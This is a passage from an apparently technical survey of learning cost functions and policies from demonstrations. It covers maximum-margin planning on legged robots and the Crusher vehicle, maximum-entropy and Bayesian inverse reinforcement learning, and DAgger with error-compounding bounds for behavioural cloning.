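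If h is linear in the features, the final cost is e^(w·f), which a robot can compute quickly. The regression also removes the sensitivity to units that Neu and Szepesvári had criticised in feature matching, because when a change of units increases a feature's values, its fitted weight shrinks by the same factor.

On another map with only blurred greyscale features, this log-linear version learned the expert's behaviour within six rounds, while the linear method again took nearly the shortest path. Exponentiating a weighted sum preserves the order of the cells' costs, so the linear method could also have ranked the terrain correctly. It must have failed because its range of costs was too narrow.

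LEARCH has less theory behind it than the linear method. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the total slack if the regression h reproduces the desired corrections exactly. In practice, the regression only approximates them, and they leave open when the algorithm will do better than its competitors.

### Legged robots

A walking robot has to choose where to put each foot, and searching over whole sequences of footsteps is slow. A* speeds up this search with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. In the MMPBoost paper, Ratliff and colleagues used the slow footstep planner as the expert. MMPBoost learned costs that let a simple two-dimensional planner reproduce the path of the robot's body, and the footstep planner then used the simple planner's costs as its heuristic. The table shows how many times fewer search nodes the footstep planner examined,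 on average, with this heuristic than with two older ones.

| Robot and setting | Compared with straight-line distance | Compared with a hand-made cost map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged HRP-2, plain heuristic | 123 | 20 |
| HRP-2, heuristic multiplied by about 2.5 | 11 | 11 |
| HRP-2, search guided by the heuristic alone | 273 | 6 |
| Four-legged LittleDog, heuristic multiplied by about 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

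The second and fourth rows matter most, because engineers normally multiplied the heuristic in this way. The speed-ups varied widely. The 123-fold average had a standard deviation of 271, so a few very hard searches account for much of it. In the second row's setting, the learned heuristic also produced somewhat more costly plans than either alternative.

To provide demonstrations for LEARCH, people steered LittleDog across rocky ground by remote control. The learner scored 961 possible positions for the next foot, using features such as how far the leg must stretch, how stable the stance would be and the shape of the ground below. The robot learned to prefer cracks in the rock that gave a firm foothold. Here, too, the published results are mostly pictures.

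In *An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion*, Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues (2010) report that a simple technique of this kind greatly reduced the work of designing LittleDog's cost function by hand. The robot crossed several kinds of rough terrain, though it also relied on constant replanning, reflexes and feedback control.

### Crusher's overhead maps

The largest tests used Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built to cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. It planned long routes from satellite and aerial data and updated them with its own cameras and laser scanners. Each source of data needed a cost function. For the overhead data, engineers had classified the terrain and chosen a cost for each class. *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation* (Silver, Sofman and colleagues, 2006) reports tests of this approach over more than 50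 kilometres.

LEARCH needed only example routes, which people drew on the overhead images. For testing, a team member who had not worked on the overhead costs drew a separate set of routes on a site of about 60 square kilometres. The loss was 0 if the planned route lay exactly on the drawn one and near 1 if it was far away. It averaged 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the engineered one, so even the learned map often led the planner along a different route.

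The saving in labour was larger. On a site of two square kilometres, Silver and colleagues timed both approaches:

| Source of the cost map | Human time (minutes) | Loss on test routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain classes, costs chosen by hand | 60 | 0.56 |
| Terrain classes, costs learned from drawn routes | 52 | 0.52 |
| Full set of features, costs learned from drawn routes | 12 | 0.43 |

Most of the improvement came from skipping the classification, which took 40 minutes and discarded useful information.

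*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported more than 150 kilometres of autonomous driving with learned overhead maps. By the following year, the total in official field tests had passed 600 kilometres. These distances show that the learned maps were reliable enough for routine use, but not that they were better than the engineered ones. To compare the two, the team drove two courses with each kind of map and added up the terrain cost estimated from Crusher's onboard sensor data.

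| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but faster, and its total cost was 23 per cent lower on one course and 15 per cent lower on the other. The onboard cost function used for scoring was hand-made, so the scoring did not favour the learned maps. But the test was small, with one run per map on each course.

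### Imperfect demonstrations

The Crusher tests also measured the benefit of the two remedies for imperfect demonstrations, which were scaled visit counts and corridors around the expert's route. Scaling clearly improved the results when people had drawn the example routes, but it made little difference when a planner had computed them from a known cost function, since those routes were already optimal. For the wide turn over grass, scaling raised the cost of grass by about 12 per cent.

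The corridor helped with smaller errors. Where people had drawn routes slightly too close to trees, the learner could shift the examples sideways onto open ground, which tripled the learned cost of trees. Wide corridors lost this benefit because they removed too much detail, so the team chose the width by testing on separate routes.

### Learning while the view changes

In *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009) took up a further problem, caused by onboard sensors. Crusher's sensors captured high-resolution terrain only out to 20 metres, and the features of an object changed as the vehicle approached, so a single map with a single correct route no longer described the task.

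The team solved this by cutting each recorded drive into many moments and treating each one as a separate example, with the features visible at that time. The planner computed a new route for every moment. The regression used only cells within view, and the robot's existing costs filled in the rest of the map.

The driver's plan at each moment is unknown, so the learner uses the route the driver took afterwards, which can be misleading. A driver who heads into a dead end, sees that it is blocked and turns round never planned that route. The team therefore trained a very flexible cost function on each recording and discarded the moments with unusually large slack, because the demonstration is probably inconsistent wherever even a flexible function can't explain it. In one test, discarding about 10 per cent of the moments reduced the loss on the rest and, slightly, on separate test routes.

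Crusher's engineers had refined the onboard cost function for more than three years, making 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimate that this work took hundreds of hours. The learned version needed about three kilometres of demonstration driving, which took a few hours.

### Costs that belong to a planner

Crusher had a global planner, which could plan any route across the map, and a local planner, which chose among a small set of short manoeuvres that the vehicle could perform. The choice of planner during training mattered because costs learned with the global planner were too low to make the local planner swerve around obstacles.

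Training with the local planner solved this but added noise, because a single short manoeuvre can rarely reproduce what a person did. The team therefore converted the demonstrations first. They learned rough costs with the global planner, used these to find the manoeuvre that best fitted the human route at each moment, and trained on those manoeuvres instead. They compared all the versions over more than 150 kilometres, with 295 trials each:

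| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Direction switches per metre | Safety stops per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered by hand | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, converted demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

The last version drove faster than the engineered one, reversed less often and put less strain on the motors. Its rate of emergency stops for safety was not significantly different, but there were only about nine stops against eight, too few to rule out a real difference in safety.

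The doubled rate in the second row is statistically significant. The costs in that row were learned from the same human driving as the others, but they were unsafe when used with a different planner from the one in training. An engineer who replaced Crusher's planner would therefore have to learn the costs again, but could reuse the old recordings.

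## 2007 to 2009: probabilistic models of imperfect experts

Crusher's engineers discarded the moments when a recording contradicted itself, but disagreement between demonstrations can also carry information. Suppose ten people drive the road-and-grass map. Five take route A, with six road cells, and five take route B, with four grass cells. The split suggests that the two routes are about equally good, but maximum-margin planning can't use this information. Let d be the amount by which B costs more than A. Each driver who took A adds a slack of 4 − d and each driver who took B adds 6 + d, so the total is 50 for every d between −6 and 4. With q = 1, the regulariser therefore determines the answer by picking the smallest permitted costs.

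Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2008 that often no single reward makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and significantly better than every alternative, either because the expert is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something the expert reacted to. Between 2007 and 2009, three groups modelled experts' mistakes by assuming that an expert picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones. Ziebart and colleagues applied this assumption to whole routes, and the other two groups applied it to single actions.

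### From feature totals to path probabilities

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals. Many mixtures of routes usually do so. If nine drivers take A and one takes B, the average totals are 5.4 road cells and 0.4 grass cells. Mixtures that include route C, with three road cells and two grass cells, can have the same totals:

| Route A | Route C | Route B | Entropy |
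| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 83% | 15% | 3% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.50 |

Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues took from a 1957 paper by E. T. Jaynes, selects the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. Here it selects the second row, because any other choice would favour some routes in a way the totals don't justify.

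To find this distribution in general, let f(ζ) be the feature totals of path ζ and f_E the expert's average totals. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

Give the first constraint a list of multipliers w and the second a multiplier η. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + η = 0.

So ln P(ζ) equals w·f(ζ) plus a constant, which means that

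P(ζ) = e^(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ e^(w·f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′.

The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as likely. In the example, B has to cost 3.45 more than A. Costs of 0.1 for road and 1.01 for grass achieve this, but so do 1 and 2.36, so the reward is still ambiguous. The model does give the reward a scale, because doubling every cost makes an imperfect driver more consistent, even though it leaves an optimal driver's route unchanged.

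The same weights also make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths is

L(w) = w·f_E − ln Z(w).

The derivative of ln Z(w) is Σ f(ζ) e^(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), the model's expected feature totals. The gradient is therefore

∇L = f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's totals minus the expected ones. When moves always succeed, L has no false maxima, so following the gradient uphill leads to the best weights. There the totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal value applies.

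If all ten drivers took route A, no finite weights would match their totals, because B and C would always have some probability. The likelihood would keep rising as the cost differences grew, so this method needs a regulariser too. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that acts much like an L1 penalty.

### One path or an average of all paths

For a single demonstration with totals f_i, the two methods minimise similar quantities, leaving aside the regulariser:

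- maximum margin: max over ζ of [ w·f(ζ) + loss(ζ) ] − w·f_i
- maximum entropy: ln Σ e^(w·f(ζ)) − w·f_i.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation to a maximum. Both methods change w in proportion to the expert's totals minus a comparison total. Maximum-margin planning takes the comparison total from one loss-augmented path, while maximum-entropy IRL uses the average over all paths.

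Suppose the expert takes route A and the current costs are 0.1 for road and 0.4 for grass. The loss-augmented planner picks B, so the margin method compares the expert's 6 road cells and 0 grass cells with B's 0 road cells and 4 grass cells. The maximum-entropy model gives A, C and B probabilities of 51, 31 and 19 per cent, so it compares the expert's counts with expected counts of 3.96 road cells and 1.36 grass cells. Both updates lower the cost of road and raise the cost of grass, but the margin update is about three times as large.

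The average seems to require a list of all paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the list with two passes over the map:

1. Work backwards from the final step. For each action, multiply e^reward by the Z of the state it leads to. Add up the results for all actions in a state to get that state's own Z.
2. Divide each action's result by its state's Z to get the probability of that action.
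3. Work forwards from the start with these probabilities to find how often the model expects to visit each state.
4. Multiply the visits by the features and add up.

The backward pass resembles value iteration with a sum in place of the maximum. The sum can grow without limit even when every step has a negative reward. For example, if the number of paths doubles with each extra step, Z is finite only when the reward per step is below −ln 2, or about −0.69.

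### When moves have uncertain outcomes

When transitions were random, the 2008 paper multiplied each path's e^reward by the probabilities of the transitions along it. This approximation assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) interprets the result as a model that matches the expert's totals while staying close to the natural dynamics of the task.

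Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explained that the 2008 formula wrongly treats an agent as if it could choose the outcome of a move, subject to a penalty for unlikely outcomes. Suppose a driver can take a detour with a reward of −2 or cross a soft slope with a reward of 0 half the time and −10 otherwise. The slope's average reward is −5, but the 2008 formula values it at ln(0.5e^0 + 0.5e^(−10)), or −0.69, and predicts that the driver will cross it 79 per cent of the time.

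The cause is the kind of entropy that the model maximises. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show, the entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness of each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising this instead leads to

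Q(s,a) = w·f(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ_a e^(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The first line now averages over outcomes, as ordinary planning does. The slope's value is −5, and the predicted chance of crossing it falls to 5 per cent. When every move succeeds, the two versions are identical. The 2010 paper also proves that, among predictors given only the dynamics and the feature totals, the causal model has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens.

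Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovered optimally, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. The controller trained by maximum-margin planning performed poorly under the true costs, because no cost function has an optimal flight that matches the demonstrated totals. The controller trained with causal entropy did better than the noisy demonstrations. This was to be expected, because the true costs were quadratic, and in that case the optimal controller for the learned costs is always at least as good as the demonstrator.

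Both versions are still used. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the 2008 path distribution, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses causal entropy for very large populations of agents.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The 2008 paper's main experiment used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Twenty-two features recorded the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. The learner used one set of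 weights for all destinations.

To save time, the maximum-entropy learner considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths. Ziebart and colleagues compared it with maximum-margin planning, with a model that applies the exponential rule to single actions, and with a plain search for the fastest route:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
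| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Single actions, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Single actions, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. It improved on the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points of shared distance, compared with 2.9 for maximum-margin planning. This is good evidence that modelling the noise helps with data from many drivers who don't all agree. But the paper doesn't state which loss the margin method used, and the choice matters because a loss can encode a measure like shared distance.

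Route probabilities can also be used in ways that a single best route can't. Ziebart and colleagues combined their model with Bayes' theorem to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. If the driver heads west, destinations in the east become less probable, because heading west is an inefficient way to start a trip to any of them.

### Noise in single actions

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already applied the exponential rule to single actions. Write Q*(s,a,R) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward is R. Their expert chooses a with probability

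P(a|s,R) = e^(αQ*(s,a,R)) / Σ_b e^(αQ*(s,b,R)).

This rule is a *softmax*, and α represents the observer's confidence in the expert. In the first two-route example, the road was worth 4.03 more than the grass. With α = 1, the driver takes the road 98 per cent of the time, and with α = 0.1 only 60 per cent. Consistent choices are therefore evidence of a large gap in value.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is pursuing the reward, not exploring, and that the expert's policy doesn't change over time. The probabilities of separate decisions can then be multiplied together. Bayes' theorem combines the product with a *prior*, the observer's belief about the reward before seeing any demonstrations:

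P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a_i|s_i,R).

The result is a *posterior* distribution over all possible rewards. An observer with no opinion about the rewards can use a uniform prior. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior is more suitable if most states probably have negligible rewards. For a task with a few valuable goals, the paper suggests a Beta distribution, which favours very high and very low rewards. Ng and Russell's L1 penalty acts as a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, so their program then returns the most probable reward under that prior.

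No formula gives the average of the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm they call PolicyWalk. It moves around a grid of reward vectors:

1. Start from a random reward vector R and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector R′ at random.
3. Evaluate the current policy under R′. If some other action is now better, repair the policy, which usually takes only a few planning steps.
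4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′)/P(R)), where P is the posterior, and otherwise stay at R.
5. Return to step 2.

After enough steps, the algorithm visits each reward vector in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited vectors can serve as the reward for planning.

The paper's formula for the posterior treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant, although it depends on R. Taken literally, the formula favours raising every reward by the same amount whatever the expert does, so a program should keep the denominator. The paper also proves that, with a uniform prior and N states, about N² sampling steps are enough if no reward exceeds a constant divided by N. It describes this limit as no real restriction because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards. But small rewards also shrink the differences between action values. Unless α grows to compensate,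 sampling is easy only because the demonstrations hardly change the prior.

In tests on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. One expert was a reinforcement learner stopped before it finished learning, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither chose its actions by a softmax over Q*, so the method tolerated some error in its model of the expert. Scale is a bigger problem, since each new reward may require more planning. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

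### Matching choices through a reward

Neu and Szepesvári first published their gradient method in 2007 as well. Like behavioural cloning, it aims to reproduce the expert's choices, but it uses a reward and a planner to produce the policy. The learner minimises

J(w) = Σ μ_E(s) [ π_w(a|s) − π_E(a|s) ]², summing over states and actions,

where π_E(a|s) is how often the expert chose a in s, μ_E(s) is the share of time the expert spent in s, and π_w is the softmax policy for the reward with weights w. The policy can then extend to states that the expert never visited.

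To follow the gradient of J, the learner must know how a change in w affects π_w. For a linear reward, the derivative of Q*(s,a) is the list of feature totals from taking a and then acting optimally, so ordinary policy evaluation can compute it. The derivative of π_w(a|s) is

β π_w(a|s) [ totals after a − average totals over all actions in s ],

where β plays the part of α. Very different weights can produce the same policy, so Neu and Szepesvári also used *natural gradients*, which measure the size of a step by how much the policy changes.

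They compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's classifier-based algorithm on 10 × 10 grids, using ten recordings of 100 steps. The error J was 0.005 with natural gradients and 0.047 with the older algorithm. When they added random noise to the features, the errors rose to 0.016 and 0.247. The comparison favours the new method because it minimises J, whereas the older algorithm is designed to match the expert's value.

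### Five algorithms on the same sentences

*Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) made a broader comparison of learning methods, treating grammatical analysis as a planning task. A state is an unfinished tree showing how the words of a sentence group into phrases, an action applies a grammar rule, and each rule has a reward. The experts are the linguists who annotated a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. The methods had to learn 3,392 weights from sentences of up to 15 words, and the experiments took about 30,000 hours of processor time.

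The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the linguists' phrases that the parser finds. The first column uses the usual single test set. The other two average over ten splits of the data.

| Training method | Single test set, regularised | Ten splits, regularised | Ten splits, no regulariser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting how often rules occur | 84.47 | 86.12 | 86.12 |
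| Multiplicative weights | 87.02 | 86.09 | 87.84 |
| Maximum margin without a loss | 86.73 | 87.25 | 87.86 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 88.16 | 88.28 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 88.11 | 87.91 | 88.45 |
| Matching single choices | 88.58 | 88.46 | 88.26 |

Matching single choices did best on the single test set, but over the ten splits the differences among the last three methods were not statistically significant. All three were significantly better than multiplicative weights and the margin method without a loss, so including the loss improves the margin method. Abbeel and Ng's projection method, without its final mixing step, scored 76.81 on the single test set, worse than simple counting.

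Maximum entropy had no clear advantage here, unlike in the taxi experiment. One likely reason is that the annotators applied a common standard, so their trees contained less disagreement than the routes of 25 drivers. Neu and Szepesvári also had to approximate the method's average over possible paths with the 50 best trees for each sentence, because the number of paths was infinite. Even with this approximation, 100 passes through the data took 13 hours, compared with about 8 for maximum-margin planning.

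### The case for keeping the margin

Maximum-margin planning needs only a fast planner and a loss. A* can find a route after examining a fraction of a large map, whereas the backward and forward passes of maximum-entropy IRL cover every state under consideration and must be rerun for each destination. This extra computation may be unnecessary if a robot needs a route and not a forecast. In the example with nine drivers on A and one on B, both methods make A the lowest-cost route, but a robot that followed the maximum-entropy policy instead of always taking A would take one of the other two routes on 17 per cent of trips.

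The guarantee of equal value applies to that random policy. A robot that drives only the most probable route no longer matches the expert's totals, so it loses the guarantee except in special cases such as the helicopter's quadratic costs. The margin method's slack, by contrast, limits the planned route's loss on every training map, whatever caused the expert's inconsistencies. But an engineer has to choose the loss, and a poor choice trains the planner to avoid the wrong errors.

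### Mistakes that the models don't describe

Ziebart and colleagues criticised softmax models of single actions with an example in which three equally good routes connect two places. At the first junction, a driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The single-action model gives route 3 a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, and these probabilities can change for the return trip. A model of whole paths gives each route a third. Neu and Szepesvári replied that many applications, including parsing, don't need the right distribution over paths to produce good behaviour.

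The path model has the opposite problem when many routes are nearly the same. Suppose a driver tosses a coin to choose between taking a motorway and going through a town, and the town has ten equally good routes through its side streets. If all eleven routes have equal costs, the path model predicts that the driver will go through the town on ten trips out of eleven. To match the driver's even split, the learner has to make each town route cost 2.3 more than the motorway, which wrongly implies that the driver dislikes the town routes. The single-action model handles this case correctly if the driver makes the choice at one junction. Which model suits a particular expert depends on whether that person compares complete routes or decides along the way.

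Softmax models of single actions also treat each mistake as independent of the rest. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will avoid it every day. Bayesian IRL counts a hundred such detours as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, so it assigns an ever higher probability to the driver disliking the bridge.

Systematic errors, such as consistently wide turns over grass, bias the path model's costs, as they did in maximum-margin planning. The drivers' grass total is higher than the model's expected total, so the gradient lowers the cost of grass. Further demonstrations with the same wide turn reinforce this error.

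## Copying actions or learning a reward: the comparison since 2010

A driver's wide turns over grass mislead a learner that infers costs, but a policy trained by behavioural cloning reproduces them. Whether that counts as success depends on what the learner is supposed to copy.

### Three kinds of mimicry

Unlike behavioural cloning, which copies single actions, maximum-margin planning copies whole routes. Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as learning costs for which the optimal policy "mimics the expert's behavior". Some AI safety researchers apply the idea more ambitiously, proposing to give a capable AI system the goal of behaving as a particular person would, instead of an objective written by engineers.

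The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why", and treats inverse reinforcement learning as the study of "why". Maximum-margin planning falls between the two because it learns a reward, but only to reproduce how the expert drives.

### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program's predictions don't affect the examples it receives later. This is true of a program that sorts photographs but not of one that steers a car, because a wrong turn changes the next camera image. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this effect can worsen the performance of a program trained to copy an expert.

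Suppose a task lasts T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. A cloned policy differs from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Write ε_t for this probability at step t. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert could have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the learner may be in states unlike any in the recordings. In the worst case it pays 1 more than the expert at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. Therefore

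extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε.

For example, a vehicle has to make 100 moves along a mountain road, with a 0.1 per cent chance of steering wrongly on each. If a kerb puts it straight back on the road after a wrong move, the expected number of errors is 0.1. Without a kerb, the vehicle goes over the edge, and the wrong move and every remaining move count as errors, so the expected number is 4.9. On a road of 200 moves, the expected number doubles to 0.2 with a kerb and nearly quadruples to 18.8 without one.

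No better bound is possible from ε alone, because growth with T² does occur in some tasks. Bagnell, one of the inventors of maximum-margin planning, adds in *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) that T should stand for how long a mistake's effects can last, which may be much shorter than the whole task. Compounding errors may also explain why the next-action classifier of 2006 predicted most moves correctly but produced poor paths.

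### Letting the expert correct the learner

Ross and Bagnell's simplest remedy was to train a separate policy for each step. The policies for the earlier steps drive up to a given step, then the expert takes over, and the policy for that step learns from what the expert does. Each policy is therefore trained on the same kinds of states it encounters in use. But a drive with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies.

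Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced this with an algorithm that trains one policy for all steps. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy perform the task. In every state it reaches, ask the expert for the right action, but don't carry that action out.
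3. Add these states and corrections to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the next round's data will include the expert's corrections from that position. Recordings of the expert alone contain few such examples, because a good driver is rarely near the edge.

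The guarantee depends on how costly a mistake is when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action followed by expert driving. Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states that the *learner* visits. Imagine that the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Extending the learner's part by one step matters only if the two disagree there, and then it costs at most u. Adding up T such extensions gives

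extra cost ≤ uTε.

On the road with a kerb, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. Without the kerb, even the expert can't undo a mistake, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. DAgger therefore helps when the expert can recover from mistakes.

Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected so far. This error stays large if no policy the learner can represent handles both the expert's states and the learner's. The proof also depends on the loss curving upwards in all directions, which the usual losses for neural networks don't do.

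Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. A linear controller set the steering from a shrunken image of the screen, and each of 20 rounds added one lap of data. With plain cloning, the kart fell off about three or four times per lap, and more laps by the human expert didn't help because they were nearly all alike. An earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart never fell after 15 rounds.

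In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its recordings therefore contained no examples of Mario standing right against one, and the cloned player often got stuck there. With DAgger, the player met this situation in training and learned to get out of it. The gain was smaller on the handwritten words that Taskar and colleagues had used, where plain cloning read 83.6 per cent of letters correctly and DAgger 85.5 per cent. Each prediction depended mostly on the image of the letter and only slightly on the previous prediction, so a mistake had little effect on the next letter.

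DAgger was also used outside games to train a small aircraft, which learned to fly between forest trees almost as well as its human pilot. When it still crashed, it had often dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

DAgger takes up the expert's time, because the expert has to judge states that the learner reached. The learner also has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a mountain road. Ross and colleagues reduce the danger by letting the expert take the controls for part of the time in early rounds.

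Maximum-margin planning offers similar protection if the map is known. In each round, the learner compares the expert's route with one its own planner chose, so it also trains on its own mistakes, but without asking the expert anything new. When the robot strays, the planner computes another route from wherever it is, although the costs there may be wrong. Ross and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches by using DAgger to train a planner's cost function.

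### Counting errors per trip

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the view that plain cloning must do worse on longer tasks. They studied cloning with *log loss*, which penalises a policy by −ln p for each recorded action to which it gave probability p. Their analysis differs from earlier ones mainly in counting errors per trip instead of per step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) describe the result and build on it in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

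The simplest case has an expert who never acts randomly and N candidate policies that don't either, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that contradicts any recorded action has an infinite log loss, so the learner picks one that agrees with all n recorded trips. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere on a fraction p of trips survives n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding up this risk over N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy departs from the expert on no more than

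ln(N/δ) / n

of trips. The length of a trip doesn't appear. If a trip can cost at most B, the expected extra cost is at most B ln(N/δ) / n.

With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recorded trips, we can be 95 per cent confident that the policy departs from the expert on at most 0.99 per cent of trips. On the mountain road, where B is 100, the extra cost is then at most 0.99. If we knew only that the policy was wrong on 0.99 per cent of *steps*, the T²ε bound would be 99, close to the worst possible.

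Both bounds are correct. A mistake can do more damage on a longer trip, but a longer trip also supplies more examples of the expert's actions, so the error per step falls. When every step can cost 1, B equals T and the new bound grows only in proportion to T. When the only cost is 1 for failing to arrive, the bound doesn't grow with T. If the expert acts randomly, the bound has a further term that shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. The size of this term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome.

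The result requires that the number of candidate policies not grow quickly with the length of the task. If the learner can choose a different rule for each of the T steps, N rules become Nᵀ combinations, and the logarithm of that number brings back a factor of T. The result also requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates or close to one of them, an assumption Bagnell had rejected as generally far too strict.

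The results from the games support Bagnell on this point. The Mario expert could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, whereas the learner saw only features of the screen. Probably no linear function of a shrunken image exactly reproduces a person's steering, either. In both games, corrections improved the learner but more recordings of the expert did not. When a flexible policy has the same information as the expert, the 2024 result is a good reason to try plain cloning with log loss before arranging for corrections.

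Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be harder to copy. Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in the worst case, a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, if the policy is smooth and adds the same kind of noise in every state.

### Two descriptions of one expert

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare cloning with a form of IRL that includes Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's causal-entropy method. The learner looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best possible policy, when every policy gets a bonus for randomness equal to β times its entropy. For each reward, the best policy is a softmax, π(a|s) = e^((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

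They prove that with unlimited demonstrations, this is the same as choosing the reward whose softmax policy makes the expert's actions most probable. With limited demonstrations, the two are still equivalent if every move succeeds.

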